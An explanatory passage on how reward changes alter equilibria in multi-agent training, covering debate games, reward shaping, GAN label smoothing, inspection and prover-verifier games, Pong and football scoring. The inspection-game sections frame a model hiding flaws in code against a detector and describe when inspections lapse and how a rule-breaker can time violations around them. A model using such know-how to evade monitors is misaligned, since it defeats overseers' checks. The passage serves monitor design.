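If *q*₁ is larger, the margin stays positive only while *p* is below *m*/(*q*₁ − *q*₂). For Kovařík's hard-to-explain flaw, on the conditional reading, this threshold is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, the same as before. If *q*₂ is larger, the penalty makes the intended behaviour more attractive. When a player has several alternatives, the designer should check each one, because the penalty may change which alternative is best.

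The simplified debate could have either of two symmetric penalties of 3 points. The first applies when the question turns out to have no agreed answer. This happens in one round in five whatever the debaters do, so the penalty lowers each debater's payoff by 0.6 points on average. The second applies whenever Bob challenges, because contested rounds take up the judge's time. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

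| | Original | Penalty if the question has no agreed answer | Penalty if Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound answer, challenged** | +1, −1 | +0.4, −1.6 | −2, −4 |
| **Sound answer, let pass** | 0, 0 | −0.6, −0.6 | 0, 0 |
| **Flawed answer, challenged** | −1, +1 | −1.6, +0.4 | −4, −2 |
| **Flawed answer, let pass** | +1, −1 | +0.4, −1.6 | +1, −1 |
| **Bob's margin for challenging a flawed answer** | 2 | 2 | −1 |

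The penalty for questions with no agreed answer would be harmless at any size, but the penalty for challenges causes a reversal. The second penalty doesn't change Alice's margins, because her share of it depends only on what Bob does. When Bob challenges, a sound answer still earns her 2 points more than a flawed one. Charging Alice as well as Bob therefore leaves the best responses the same as under the earlier fee of 3 for Bob alone, and Bob again lets everything pass.

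The reversal persists even when the rewards sum to zero again, so the nonzero sum is not its cause. If the designer adds 6 to Alice's payoff whenever Bob challenges, the payoffs in every cell sum to zero. The added term depends only on Bob's action, so no best response changes and Bob still does best to keep quiet. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) uses the term "zero-sum equivalent" for games like this, which a designer can turn into zero-sum games without changing any player's incentives.

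The common-interest part also shows which outcome the players would choose if they could make a deal. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes a solution in which they choose the outcome that maximizes this part, and one then pays the other an amount based on the zero-sum part. Under the penalty for challenges, the common-interest part is −3 if Bob challenges and 0 if he does not, so the debaters would agree to leave answers unchallenged.

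### Games of many steps

Real debates have many turns, and a single verdict at the end shows little about which statements led to it. Designers therefore often add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. For example, they might reward a debater each time the judge moves towards its side. Potential-based shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing the equilibria.

A state is the situation at a given moment, such as the transcript so far. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which may differ between players. For a move from state *s* to state *s*′, the player receives an extra reward of

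*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here *γ* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. Over *n* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

*F*(*s*₀, *s*₁) + *γF*(*s*₁, *s*₂) + … + *γ*ⁿ⁻¹*F*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ) = *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If all final states have potential zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left, and the players cannot affect it.

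Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and Alice's potential measures how far the judge leans towards her. It is 0 at the start, 0.6 after her opening statement, 0.2 after Bob's reply and 0 once the debate ends. Her discounted extra rewards are +0.54, −0.378 and −0.162, which sum to zero. Alice gets immediate credit for a persuasive opening, but her total discounted reward for the debate still comes only from the verdict.

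Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that when every player's shaping has this form, the game has the same equilibria with and without it. The result holds for any number of players and does not require zero-sum rewards. Their proof extends the one-step argument. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so comparisons between actions do not change. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of this half of the theorem while Lu, Schwartz and Givigi's paper was under review.

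The other half states that the potential-based form is necessary, but only in the sense that for a shaping rule without it, there may exist a game in which the rule changes the equilibrium. Lu and colleagues build one with three states. A player can go straight to the final state for a small reward, say 0.5, or go through an intermediate state for no reward. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering the intermediate state, the detour yields 1 and becomes the player's best action. A potential-based rule would have subtracted the bonus on the next step. The example proves that a bonus of the wrong form can change the best action, but not that it will do so in any particular game.

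A penalty for an unclear verdict cannot be potential-based if all final states have potential zero. Shaping then adds −Φ(*s*) to the reward for the last step however the debate ends, but the penalty must make the reward lower for an unclear ending than for a clear one. Giving the unclear ending a potential of −*c*/*γ*, where *c* is the penalty, would produce the right deduction. But *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) would then remain in the discounted sum of shaping rewards and depend on the verdict, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The same problem can arise by accident. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the potential is minus the distance to a goal, so it is zero at the goal but not where a run hits a time limit somewhere else.

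Potential-based shaping therefore can't fix a bad final reward. If a penalty has made silence the only equilibrium, silence remains the only equilibrium after shaping, no matter how much intermediate reward the designer gives for criticism.

### Where the guarantee stops

The terms cancel only if the shaping and the learner use the same discount factor. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight simulated agents to carry items between machines in a factory. In most experiments they used a discount factor of 1 for the shaping and 0.95 for the learning. With these values, Alice's extra rewards in the example above would be +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, which add up to about +0.04 after discounting. In effect, she earns 5% of the potential of each state along the way, so she gains by keeping the judge on her side longer, whoever wins.

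This can add up in a long game. Measured from the start of the debate, Alice collects about 0.55 if the judge leans 0.6 towards her through fifty intermediate states, while a reward of 1 for winning at the end is worth only about 0.08. Ritz and colleagues considered the practical effect negligible in their case, and noted that their deep-network learners had no proven optimality guarantee anyway. But their agents were cooperating, and the potential differences replaced the task reward instead of adding to it, so this is weak evidence about adversarial games.

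Shaping can also affect which equilibrium the players learn, a caveat that Garrido-Merchán attributes to Devlin and Kudenko. For example, with a penalty of 0.95 for unclear debates, mutual criticism and mutual silence were both equilibria, and potential-based shaping preserves both. Shaping that gives early credit for criticism might raise the initial rate of criticism above the 53% tipping point, but a poorly chosen potential could push the players towards silence.

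In practice, the potential may come from a judge or a value estimate that is still training, so it changes over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the terms still cancel if a state has the same potential when the player arrives and when it leaves on the next step. The shaping then also preserves the equilibria of games with several players. The theorem does not establish whether a changing potential speeds up or slows down learning in a finite run.

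### Equivalence by ranking and by observed play

Abboud and Gal (2026) prove in *ARMS* that a new reward rule leaves best responses and equilibria unchanged if, for each player and with the other players' policies fixed, it ranks every possible run of the game in the same order as the old rule. Their method replaces an infrequent reward with a learned one that is meant to preserve this order. The proof requires an environment with no randomness and opponents whose actions follow predictably from what has happened.

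The result does not extend to mixed strategies. In the original debate table, raising Bob's payoff for catching a flawed answer from 1 to 3 preserves the order of his four payoffs but lowers the share of Alice's answers that are flawed at equilibrium from one third to one fifth. When outcomes are uncertain, a player cares about the distances between payoffs as well as their order. A learned reward will also match the ranking only approximately. In Abboud and Gal's path-finding experiments, agents that explored too little could settle into moving back and forth to collect a small reward.

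Even multiplying all payoffs by a constant can change behaviour if training includes a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. Players then choose better actions more often, but not always. With a bonus weight of 1 and a margin of 2, Bob challenges about 88% of flawed answers. Halving his payoffs reduces this to 73%, although his best response is the same. A term that depends only on Alice's action still has no effect.

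*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) looks for every reward function consistent with players' observed behaviour in zero-sum games with this kind of regularisation. It finds that the answer is unique only when the equilibrium satisfies a rank condition. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that produces approximately the same best responses as the true one, and shows that even this is sometimes impossible. So if players behave alike under two reward rules, a designer can't conclude from this alone that the rules are equivalent. It is safer to compare the payoffs directly, including those for actions that the players rarely take.

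### Softening a discriminator's targets

In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator estimates the probability *D* that an image is real, and its usual training targets are 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, derive its best response. At any given image, let p_data be the probability density of real images and p_model the density of generated ones. The discriminator chooses *D* to maximise

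p_data log *D* + p_model log(1 − *D*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *D* = p_data/(p_data + p_model), the share of images at that point that are real.

Developers sometimes soften the targets so that the discriminator doesn't become overconfident, a technique called label smoothing. One-sided smoothing lowers the target for real images to 0.9 and leaves the other at 0. The best response becomes 0.9 p_data/(p_data + p_model), which is the old one multiplied by 0.9. Two-sided smoothing also raises the target for generated images to 0.1. The best response is then

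(0.9 p_data + 0.1 p_model)/(p_data + p_model).

If *r* is the share of real images, this equals 0.1 + 0.8*r*. It falls to 0.1 where there are no real images, while the one-sided version falls towards zero.

Suppose the generator produces an image at a point where 1% of images are real, and could move to a point where 2% are. Under one common loss, −log *D*, the generator tries to maximize log *D*.

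| Share of images that are real | Ordinary targets | Real target 0.9 | Targets 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | *D* = 0.010 | *D* = 0.009 | *D* = 0.108 |
| **2%** | *D* = 0.020 | *D* = 0.018 | *D* = 0.116 |
| **Gain in log *D* from moving** | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

One-sided smoothing is harmless to the generator here. Multiplying *D* by 0.9 adds the same constant, log 0.9, to the generator's payoff for every image, so the generator gains as much as before from moving towards real data. When both targets are smoothed, it gains only about a tenth as much. Ghojogh and colleagues recommend one-sided smoothing because, where real images are rare and generated ones are common, two-sided smoothing does not move the generator close enough to the real data.

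Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, found that the problem with two-sided smoothing depends on the generator's loss. They compared −log *D* with the original loss, log(1 − *D*), which makes the generator's interests exactly opposed to the discriminator's. If this loss also uses the softened target of 0.1, the training signal to make an image look more real has strength *D* − 0.1. This is 0.008 when *D* is 0.108 and zero when *D* is 0.1. If *D* falls to 0.05, the signal reverses and training pushes the generator to make its images look less real. *D* can fall this low while the discriminator is still learning, although its best response never goes below 0.1.

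With the −log *D* loss and a softened target of 0.9, the strength is 0.9 − *D*, or 0.85 when *D* is 0.05, so there is no reversal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem does not exist with this loss, based on these derivations, which they did not test by training. They are right about the reversal, but their calculation takes the discriminator's output at each image as given, so it omits how little that output varies between an unrealistic image and a slightly better one. This small variation still weakens the generator's incentive under −log *D*.

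## Solving for equilibrium when a penalty changes the opponent's behaviour

When a new reward rule changes the differences between a player's own payoffs, the designer has to solve the game under both rules to see the rule's effect. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, a heavier punishment for bad behaviour may change how the opponent behaves while the punished player behaves as before.

### The inspection game

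The standard example is the inspection game. One player, the rule-breaker, decides whether to break a rule, and the other, the inspector, decides whether to check. In a training game, the rule-breaker might be a model that can hide a flaw in the code it writes, and the inspector a detector that can choose to review the code closely. Breaking the rule adds *g* to the rule-breaker's payoff, but subtracts *p* if the inspector checks. Checking subtracts *k* from the inspector's payoff, but adds *r* if there is a violation. The rule-breaker's payoff comes first in each cell.

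| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | *g* − *p*, *r* − *k* | *g*, 0 |
| **No violation** | 0, −*k* | 0, 0 |

When *p* > *g* and *r* > *k*, the inspector wants to check only if the rule-breaker violates, and the rule-breaker wants to violate only if the inspector doesn't check. One of them therefore has a reason to switch from any pair of pure strategies, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

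To find the equilibrium, let *x* be the probability of a violation. Checking earns the inspector *xr* − *k* on average, and not checking earns 0, so the inspector should always check if *x* is above *k*/*r* and never check if *x* is below it. The inspector is willing to randomise only when *x* equals *k*/*r*. Similarly, if the inspector checks with probability *y*, a violation earns the rule-breaker *g* − *yp* on average, so the rule-breaker is willing to randomise only when *y* equals *g*/*p*. At equilibrium, therefore, violations occur at rate *k*/*r* and inspections at rate *g*/*p*.

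A player randomises only if both its actions have the same expected payoff, which happens only when the opponent chooses its own actions with a particular frequency. The inspector's payoffs therefore determine how often the rule-breaker violates, and the rule-breaker's payoffs determine how often the inspector checks.

With *g* = 2, *p* = 5, *k* = 1 and *r* = 4, violations occur in 25% of rounds and inspections in 40%. The last column gives the share of all rounds in which a violation goes unchecked.

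| | Violations | Inspections | Unchecked violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting values** | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| **Punishment doubled to 10** | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| **Gain from a violation halved to 1** | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| **Inspector's reward doubled to 8** | 12.5% | 40% | 7.5% |
| **Inspection cost halved to 0.5** | 12.5% | 40% | 7.5% |

Doubling the punishment leaves violations at 25% and halves inspections, so more violations go unchecked. The designer could have reduced violations by raising the inspector's reward or reducing how much reward the inspector loses by checking.

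The argument comes from Tsebelis, who applied it to speeding drivers and the police. He accepted that a heavier fine may well reduce speeding at first. But the police then notice that there are fewer speeders to catch and patrol less, drivers notice the reduced patrols, and both keep adjusting until speeding returns to its old rate. He showed that rewarding good behaviour also leaves the equilibrium violation rate unchanged. In the example above, a bonus of 1 for not violating would lower inspections from 40% to 20% and leave violations at 25%.

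The formula also covers the simplified debate between Alice and Bob if a flawed answer counts as a violation and a challenge as an inspection. A wasted challenge lowers Bob's payoff by 1 compared with staying silent, so *k* is 1. A successful challenge raises it by 2, which equals *r* − *k*, so *r* is 3. *k*/*r* is therefore one third, which matches the rate of flawed answers found earlier. A fee for each challenge increases *k*, and the reversal begins where *k* exceeds *r* and the formula stops applying.

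### When the inspector gains from the punishment

*Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reaches the same result in two further models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more strategies, but compares them with models by others that do not. Letting the inspector keep the fine is one way to avoid this result. In a game described in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), an inspection costs *c* and catches a violator with probability *λ*, in which case the inspector receives the fine *f*. If a violation goes undetected, the violator gains *l* and the inspector loses the same amount. Violations occur at rate *c*/[*λ*(*l* + *f*)] and inspections at rate *l*/[*λ*(*l* + *f*)].

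A larger fine lowers both the violation rate and the inspection rate. Let *c* = 1, *l* = 2 and *λ* = 0.8. With a fine of 3, violations occur in 25% of rounds and inspections in 50%. With a fine of 8, these rates fall to 12.5% and 25%. The fine still doesn't deter anyone directly, but it is now also part of the inspector's reward.

In a zero-sum training game, any point one player loses goes to the other, so a heavier punishment always works this way. If Alice loses 2 points instead of 1 for a flawed answer that Bob challenges, and Bob gains 2 instead of 1, the share of flawed answers falls from one third to one quarter. The paradox arises when the designer increases the rule-breaker's punishment without changing the opponent's rewards. This is easy to do when each player has its own reward rule, and it seems natural because the rule-breaker is the one misbehaving.

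### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. After the subjects earned money in a quiz, half became potential thieves and half became inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each also had an inspector, who could spend 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a theft. The punishment was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 in the other 15. Half the sessions began with the light punishment and the others with the heavy one.

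According to the theory, the heavier punishment should have left thefts at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. The observed figures below are ranges covering the middle half of the rounds. The first range is for sessions that began with the light punishment, and the second is for those that began with the heavy one.

| | Light punishment | Heavy punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Thefts predicted** | 50% | 50% |
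| **Thefts observed** | 54–66%, 64–72% | 33–46%, 44–52% |
| **Inspections predicted** | 83% | 20% |
| **Inspections observed** | 48–56%, 54–64% | 31–40%, 42–56% |

Inspections fell by much less than the theory predicts, and thefts also fell. In a preliminary analysis of the experiment, Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, estimated that the heavier punishment reduced thefts by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15, whereas the theory predicts reductions of 0 and 63.

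The thieves responded to the inspectors, but only partly. Under the heavy punishment, theft is profitable only if inspectors check less than 20% of the time. The inspectors mistakenly checked far more often than that, so it made sense to steal less. Under the light punishment, they checked too little, and theft was profitable. A thief who knew the inspection rate would have stolen every time under the light punishment and never under the heavy one.

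Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, also reports that a heavier punishment reduced both inspections and crime, and that people learned slowly. It has the same design and number of subjects as Rauhut and Junker's paper, so it probably reports the same experiment and should not count as a replication. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory on 200 people by varying the inspectors' reward. A higher reward reduced crime, as predicted, but also led to more inspections, which the theory rules out. Goeree and Holt (2001) found a similar pattern in matching-pennies games, in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. People responded to their own payoffs more than the theory predicts.

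So the crossed effect exists, but people also respond directly to their own incentives. Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this pattern with simulated players who estimate the opponent's behaviour from experience. When the players always chose the better action given their estimate, their average behaviour matched the equilibrium, with large swings around it. When the researchers added random noise to the players' decisions, punishment began to deter theft. A mixture of roughly half noise and half calculation fitted the human data well. The researchers admit that the results depend on the kind of noise, and they chose the amount of noise to fit the same data, so the simulations offer only a possible explanation.

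Developers often add this kind of noise to training games deliberately, through the entropy bonus described in the last section. In the inspection game with the starting values above, a bonus weight of 1 gives a calculated equilibrium of 31% violations and 56% inspections. Doubling the punishment reduces these to 13% and 39%, much as in the laboratory. With a weight of 0.1, doubling the punishment reduces violations only from 24% to 22%, while inspections fall from 42% to 21%.

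A short trial with a high bonus could therefore make a heavier punishment look very effective. If the developers lowered the bonus later in training, most of the benefit would disappear. It would be safer to compare punishments at the bonus weight they intend to finish with.

### Populations in which a strategy can die out

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) offer a different defence of punishment in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. They simulate a population of citizens and a smaller population of inspectors, both of which learn by imitation. At each step, a randomly chosen citizen and inspector play a round, and so do another citizen and inspector. The first citizen then compares payoffs with the second citizen, and the first inspector with the second inspector. If the second did better, the first may copy their strategy, with a probability proportional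 to the difference in payoff.

If both populations are infinitely large, the rates of crime and inspection cycle endlessly around *k*/*r* and *g*/*p*, which are also their exact averages over a full cycle. A heavier punishment therefore leaves average crime unchanged, but it does affect the size of the swings. If crime and inspection both start at 50%, a very large punishment makes crime peak close to 100%.

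In finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side, and it never returns because players can only copy each other. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting to see which strategy disappears, including one setting with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime almost always died out when the punishment was very large, but it also died out when the punishment was barely larger than the gain from crime. Criminals were most likely to take over at intermediate punishments.

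When the punishment is very large, citizens who see a criminal caught and punished have a strong reason to obey the law, and a punished criminal is almost certain to copy a law-abiding citizen. Inspectors adjust very slowly, so crime can disappear before they cut back on inspections. When the punishment is light, the cycle passes close to the point where every inspector inspects. If chance eliminates the few who don't inspect, that strategy can't return, and criminals will always do worse than law-abiding citizens.

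With extremely few inspectors, the punishment and the gain no longer affect the outcome. If crime starts above *k*/*r*, inspectors quickly settle on inspecting and crime dies out. If it starts below *k*/*r*, they settle on not inspecting and everyone becomes a criminal, which makes a low initial crime rate the dangerous case.

These results concern which strategy goes extinct, not the equilibrium that Tsebelis studied. The effect of a very large punishment also depends on how the model turns payoff differences into probabilities. It divides every difference, for citizens and inspectors alike, by the largest one in the game. Raising the punishment therefore makes the inspectors adapt more slowly, even though their own rewards haven't changed. A training algorithm that rescales each player's rewards separately would remove this link, and with it the paper's explanation for the effect.

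Extinction is still relevant to training. A model that has stopped sampling a behaviour gets no rewards from it, so a rule-breaker that has stopped violating may never learn that the detector has stopped checking. A developer would see no violations and few inspections and might think the punishment had worked, even though the rule-breaker would gain by violating. It might start again if later training made its outputs more varied.

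### An inspector that commits in advance

So far, both players have chosen without knowing the other's strategy. Now suppose the inspector announces an inspection rate first and must keep to it. If *p* is 5 and the inspector commits to checking 41% of the time, a violation earns 2 − 0.41 × 5 = −0.05 on average, so the rule-breaker does best to behave. If *p* is 10, a rate of 21% is enough. With commitment, punishment deters violations entirely in both cases, as people usually expect it to, and the heavier punishment cuts inspections by nearly half.

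A detector trained on the payoffs above would not commit in this way, however, because it is rewarded only for catching violations. If it could move first, it would choose the rate that led to the most violations. Committing to a rate of 39% would make violations just worthwhile, so the rule-breaker would violate every time and the detector would earn 0.39 × 3 = 1.17 per round. If it deterred violations instead, it would lose 0.41 per round.

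von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, states the condition that rules this out. At the inspection rate that makes the rule-breaker indifferent, the inspector must prefer that it behaves. A designer can arrange this by charging the inspector for every violation, caught or not. The charge has to exceed *rg*/*p*, which is 1.6 if the punishment is 5 and 0.8 if it is 10.

This charge depends only on the opponent's action, so by the test in the last section it is harmless when the players choose simultaneously. It matters here because an inspector who moves first can influence that action. The test therefore doesn't carry over to games in which one player commits first.

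Von Stengel's own model is a longer game in which the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The player under inspection, whom he calls the inspectee, can see each inspection as it happens, and the game ends if the inspector catches a violation. The inspector commits to its probabilities by using something like a roulette wheel, whose odds the inspectee can verify. Michael Maschler had studied this kind of commitment for a single violation, and von Stengel extends the analysis to several violations with different rewards.

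The smallest case has two periods, one inspection and one possible violation. Suppose that if a violation goes uncaught, the inspectee gains 1 point and the inspector loses 1. If it is caught, the inspectee loses 1 point and the inspector loses 0.5. With or without commitment, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability one third. Without commitment, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability two thirds, and the inspector loses two thirds of a point on average. With commitment, the inspectee behaves in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used its inspection. The inspector's average loss falls to one third of a point, and the inspectee's average payoff stays the same.

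When the inspection probability is exactly one third, the inspectee is indifferent between behaving and violating in the first period. It behaves at equilibrium because otherwise the inspector could raise the probability slightly and make behaving the better choice. In the general game, the inspectee also behaves while any inspections remain, then violates in every remaining period until it has made all the violations it intended.

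In a training game, the simplest way to commit to an inspection rate is to take the decision to inspect away from the detector. The designer can select outputs for review at random with a fixed probability, so that the detector learns only how to find flaws in them. This probability should be comfortably above *g*/*p*, because an average loss of 0.05 is hard to detect for a rule-breaker that has to learn the rate from experience. At an inspection rate of 50%, with a punishment of 5, the average loss from violating is 0.5, which is much easier to learn.

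### Provers and verifiers

Commitment, which changes how often players take each action in the inspection game, can determine whether a prover-verifier game has a useful outcome at all. In this game, a verifier judges whether a claim is correct, and a more capable prover tries to convince it, whether or not the claim is true. The designer hopes that the prover will learn to give arguments the verifier can check. In 2021, Anil and colleagues showed that the same payoffs can have good or bad equilibria depending on who moves first.

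In a small invented example, 60% of claims are true. The prover can either give checkable proofs for true claims and vague arguments for false ones, or give vague arguments for all claims. Nobody can forge a proof of a false claim. The verifier can accept every claim or only those with proofs. The prover's payoff is the share of claims the verifier accepts, and the verifier's payoff is the share it judges correctly.

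| | Verifier accepts everything | Verifier accepts only proofs |
|---|---|---|
| **Prover gives proofs of true claims** | 100%, 60% | 60%, 100% |
| **Prover is always vague** | 100%, 60% | 0%, 40% |

If the verifier commits first, it should accept only proofs. The prover's best response is to supply them, so the verifier is always right. If the prover commits first, it should always be vague. The verifier can then rely only on the fact that most claims are true, so it accepts everything and is right only 60% of the time.

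If the prover and verifier choose simultaneously, both outcomes are equilibria. In the bad one, the prover has no reason to supply proofs because the verifier accepts everything, and the verifier has no reason to require proofs because it never sees any. If producing a proof reduced the prover's reward even slightly, the prover would strictly prefer to stay vague.

The player that speaks first is not necessarily the one that commits first. The prover speaks first in every round because the verifier needs an argument to judge, but the verifier can commit first if its standards are fixed before the prover learns to argue. In training, the player that commits first is roughly the one whose strategy stays fixed while the other adapts to it. A developer who trains the prover thoroughly against each version of the verifier before updating the verifier therefore approximates a game in which the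 verifier leads. Training the verifier thoroughly against each version of the prover instead favours the prover, even under the same reward rule.

### Recording the order of play

For any proposed reward rule, the designer should therefore write down the payoffs and which player, if any, commits first. If neither player commits first, the formula *k*/*r* applies to the inspection game, and a heavier punishment for the rule-breaker will mainly reduce inspections. If one does, the designer should also work out which commitment that player would choose under its own rewards, since an inspector paid per catch would choose one that invites violations.

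What each player can observe during and between rounds also matters. In von Stengel's game, the inspectee can count inspections, so it waits until they run out. A detector with a fixed number of reviews per batch would create the same incentive if the rule-breaker could tell how many were left. Deciding at random whether to review each output, independently of the others, would avoid this. The inspector in von Stengel's game never learns about violations in periods it did not inspect, but this matters less because its best strategy does not depend on them.

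Finally, the designer should count the equilibria under both the old rule and the new one. The inspection game has one equilibrium, so solving it gives a single prediction to test. The prover-verifier game in the table has a good one and a bad one when the players choose simultaneously, and a designer who finds only the good one does not yet know what the rule rewards. A penalty that preserves a good equilibrium may also create a bad one, as penalties between 0.9 and 1 for an unclear debate did.

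## Varying the size of the change in Pong and in football

In a game with four outcomes, a designer can calculate the penalty at which a best response changes. Most training games are too large for that, and players that learn by trial and error may not change their behaviour exactly at the calculated penalty. The designer can instead run a sweep, which means training players under several sizes of the rule change and measuring what they do. An early experiment with the video game Pong and football's move from two to three points for a win show why one or two sizes are not enough.

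### Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. A player scores a point when the other misses, and the first to 21 wins. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two players against each other with deep Q-learning. In this method, a neural network estimates the future reward from each possible action, and the player usually takes the best one. Each player had its own network, saw only the screen, and could move up, move down, stay still or "fire" to serve the ball. The player who scored the last point had to serve next.

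A player who conceded a point always received a reward of −1. The reward for scoring, written *ρ*, ranged from +1, which is the ordinary zero-sum game, to −1, where both players lose 1 whenever the ball goes out of play. The researchers wanted the −1 rule to teach the players to cooperate in keeping the ball in play. For each of nine values of *ρ*, they trained a pair of players for 12.5 million steps and then recorded ten games between them. The table gives the averages.

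| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **+1** | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| **+0.75** | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| **+0.5** | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| **+0.25** | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| **0** | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| **−0.25** | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| **−0.5** | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| **−0.75** | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| **−1** | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

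Lowering *ρ* shrinks the zero-sum part of the game and enlarges the common-interest part, which is a penalty that both players receive when the rally ends. At *ρ* = 1, each point has zero-sum stakes of 1 and there is no shared penalty. At *ρ* = 0, the stakes and the penalty are both 0.5. At *ρ* = −1, the stakes are 0 and the penalty is 1.

Serving times are the easiest to explain. A player who is due to serve can wait, which earns nothing, or start another rally. If the players are equally good, each wins half the rallies, so a rally earns (*ρ* − 1)/2 on average. That is −0.25 when *ρ* is 0.5 and −0.5 when *ρ* is 0. While *ρ* is positive, serving can still be worthwhile when the opponent is badly placed, but the smaller *ρ* is, the worse placed the opponent has to be. Once *ρ* is zero or negative, no rally can earn more than 0, so it is best never to serve.

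The games continued only because the players sometimes acted at random. In the recorded games, each player chose a random action in 1% of frames, and one random action in four was to fire. A player that never chose to serve would therefore serve by accident after about 400 frames, which roughly matches the table from *ρ* = 0 downwards. This delay depended on the rate of random actions set for the test, and with no random actions, play would presumably have stopped for good. During most of training the rate was 5%, so an accidental serve took only about 80 frames, and a developer who watched only the training games could easily have missed that the players were refusing to serve.

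(Even at *ρ* = 1, equally good players have nothing to gain from serving, since a rally earns 0 on average. They may have served promptly because they were too optimistic. Both networks predicted a future reward of about 0.5 in most situations, a known bias of Q-learning.)

Once the ball is in play, a negative *ρ* makes an endless rally the best outcome, because even scoring is penalised. But a player that expects the rally to end soon would still rather score than concede. Suppose it has a shot that is certain to score, and that if it plays safe instead, the rally will end with some probability, with either player equally likely to concede. Ignoring what happens after the point, at *ρ* = −0.25 the player should take the shot if the probability of the rally ending is above 40%. The threshold rises to 67% at −0.5 and 86% at −0.75. At *ρ* = −1, scoring is penalised as heavily as conceding,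 so the shot is never worth taking.

Beginners lose the ball constantly, so a mild penalty gives them little reason to cooperate. This fits the results, in which hits per point rose only from 4.31 to 6.20 as *ρ* fell from 0 to −0.5, then jumped to about 410 at −0.75 and 655 at −1. In the longest rallies, both players moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball horizontally to each other. There, a random move can only push a paddle down, and the player corrected it on the next step.

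The drop in hits between *ρ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0 is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that as the reward for scoring shrinks, a rally becomes mostly a risk, so the safest choice is to score quickly and then refuse to serve. At *ρ* = 0.25, the players also bounced the ball off the walls more than under any other rule, which the researchers associate with aggressive play. But at *ρ* = 0 the rallies were just as short, even though the players used the walls slightly less than in the zero-sum game.

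The players may also have learned to defend less well because the reward signal was weaker. Scoring is 2 points better than conceding at *ρ* = 1 but only 1 point better at *ρ* = 0. In the journal version of the study, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values had the same sum under every rule. Rescaling doesn't change best responses, but it can change how well the players learn. The journal version again reports a sudden increase in hits at *ρ* = −0.75 and a refusal to serve at *ρ* = 0 and below. It describes no fall in hits at intermediate values, so that part of the earlier table is the least certain.

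The length of the long rallies also varies widely between games. At *ρ* = −1 the average is 655 hits with a standard deviation of 543, because the players sometimes settled into the endless rally and sometimes lost the ball first. At *ρ* = −0.75 the standard deviation is larger than the average. The ten games for each value came from the same trained pair, so these figures don't show how much a second pair might have differed. Pong is also just one simple game, and the networks are tiny by current standards.

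The experiment shows how a cautious trial can mislead. Suppose a designer wanted longer rallies but lowered the reward for scoring only to 0. Rallies would become 40% shorter and the players would stop serving, so the designer would probably give up the idea. But at *ρ* = −1, rallies are about 90 times as long as in the zero-sum game, though the players still do not serve.

The players' average reward per point would not have helped. In every point one player scores and the other concedes, so the average is always (*ρ* − 1)/2, however they play. Reward per frame is more informative, but it improves both when the players keep the ball in play, as the designer wanted, and when they never serve it.

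### Three points for a win

Football leagues traditionally gave two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. English football raised a win to three points in 1981, and leagues elsewhere followed in the mid-1990s, after FIFA, the sport's governing body, adopted the rule for the 1994 World Cup. The purpose was to encourage attacking play.

On a scale where a win is +1 and a loss is −1, a draw was worth 0 under the old rule and is worth −1/3 under the new one (two thirds of the new points, minus 1). If teams try to maximise their average points, the change is equivalent to penalising each team by 1/3 for a draw.

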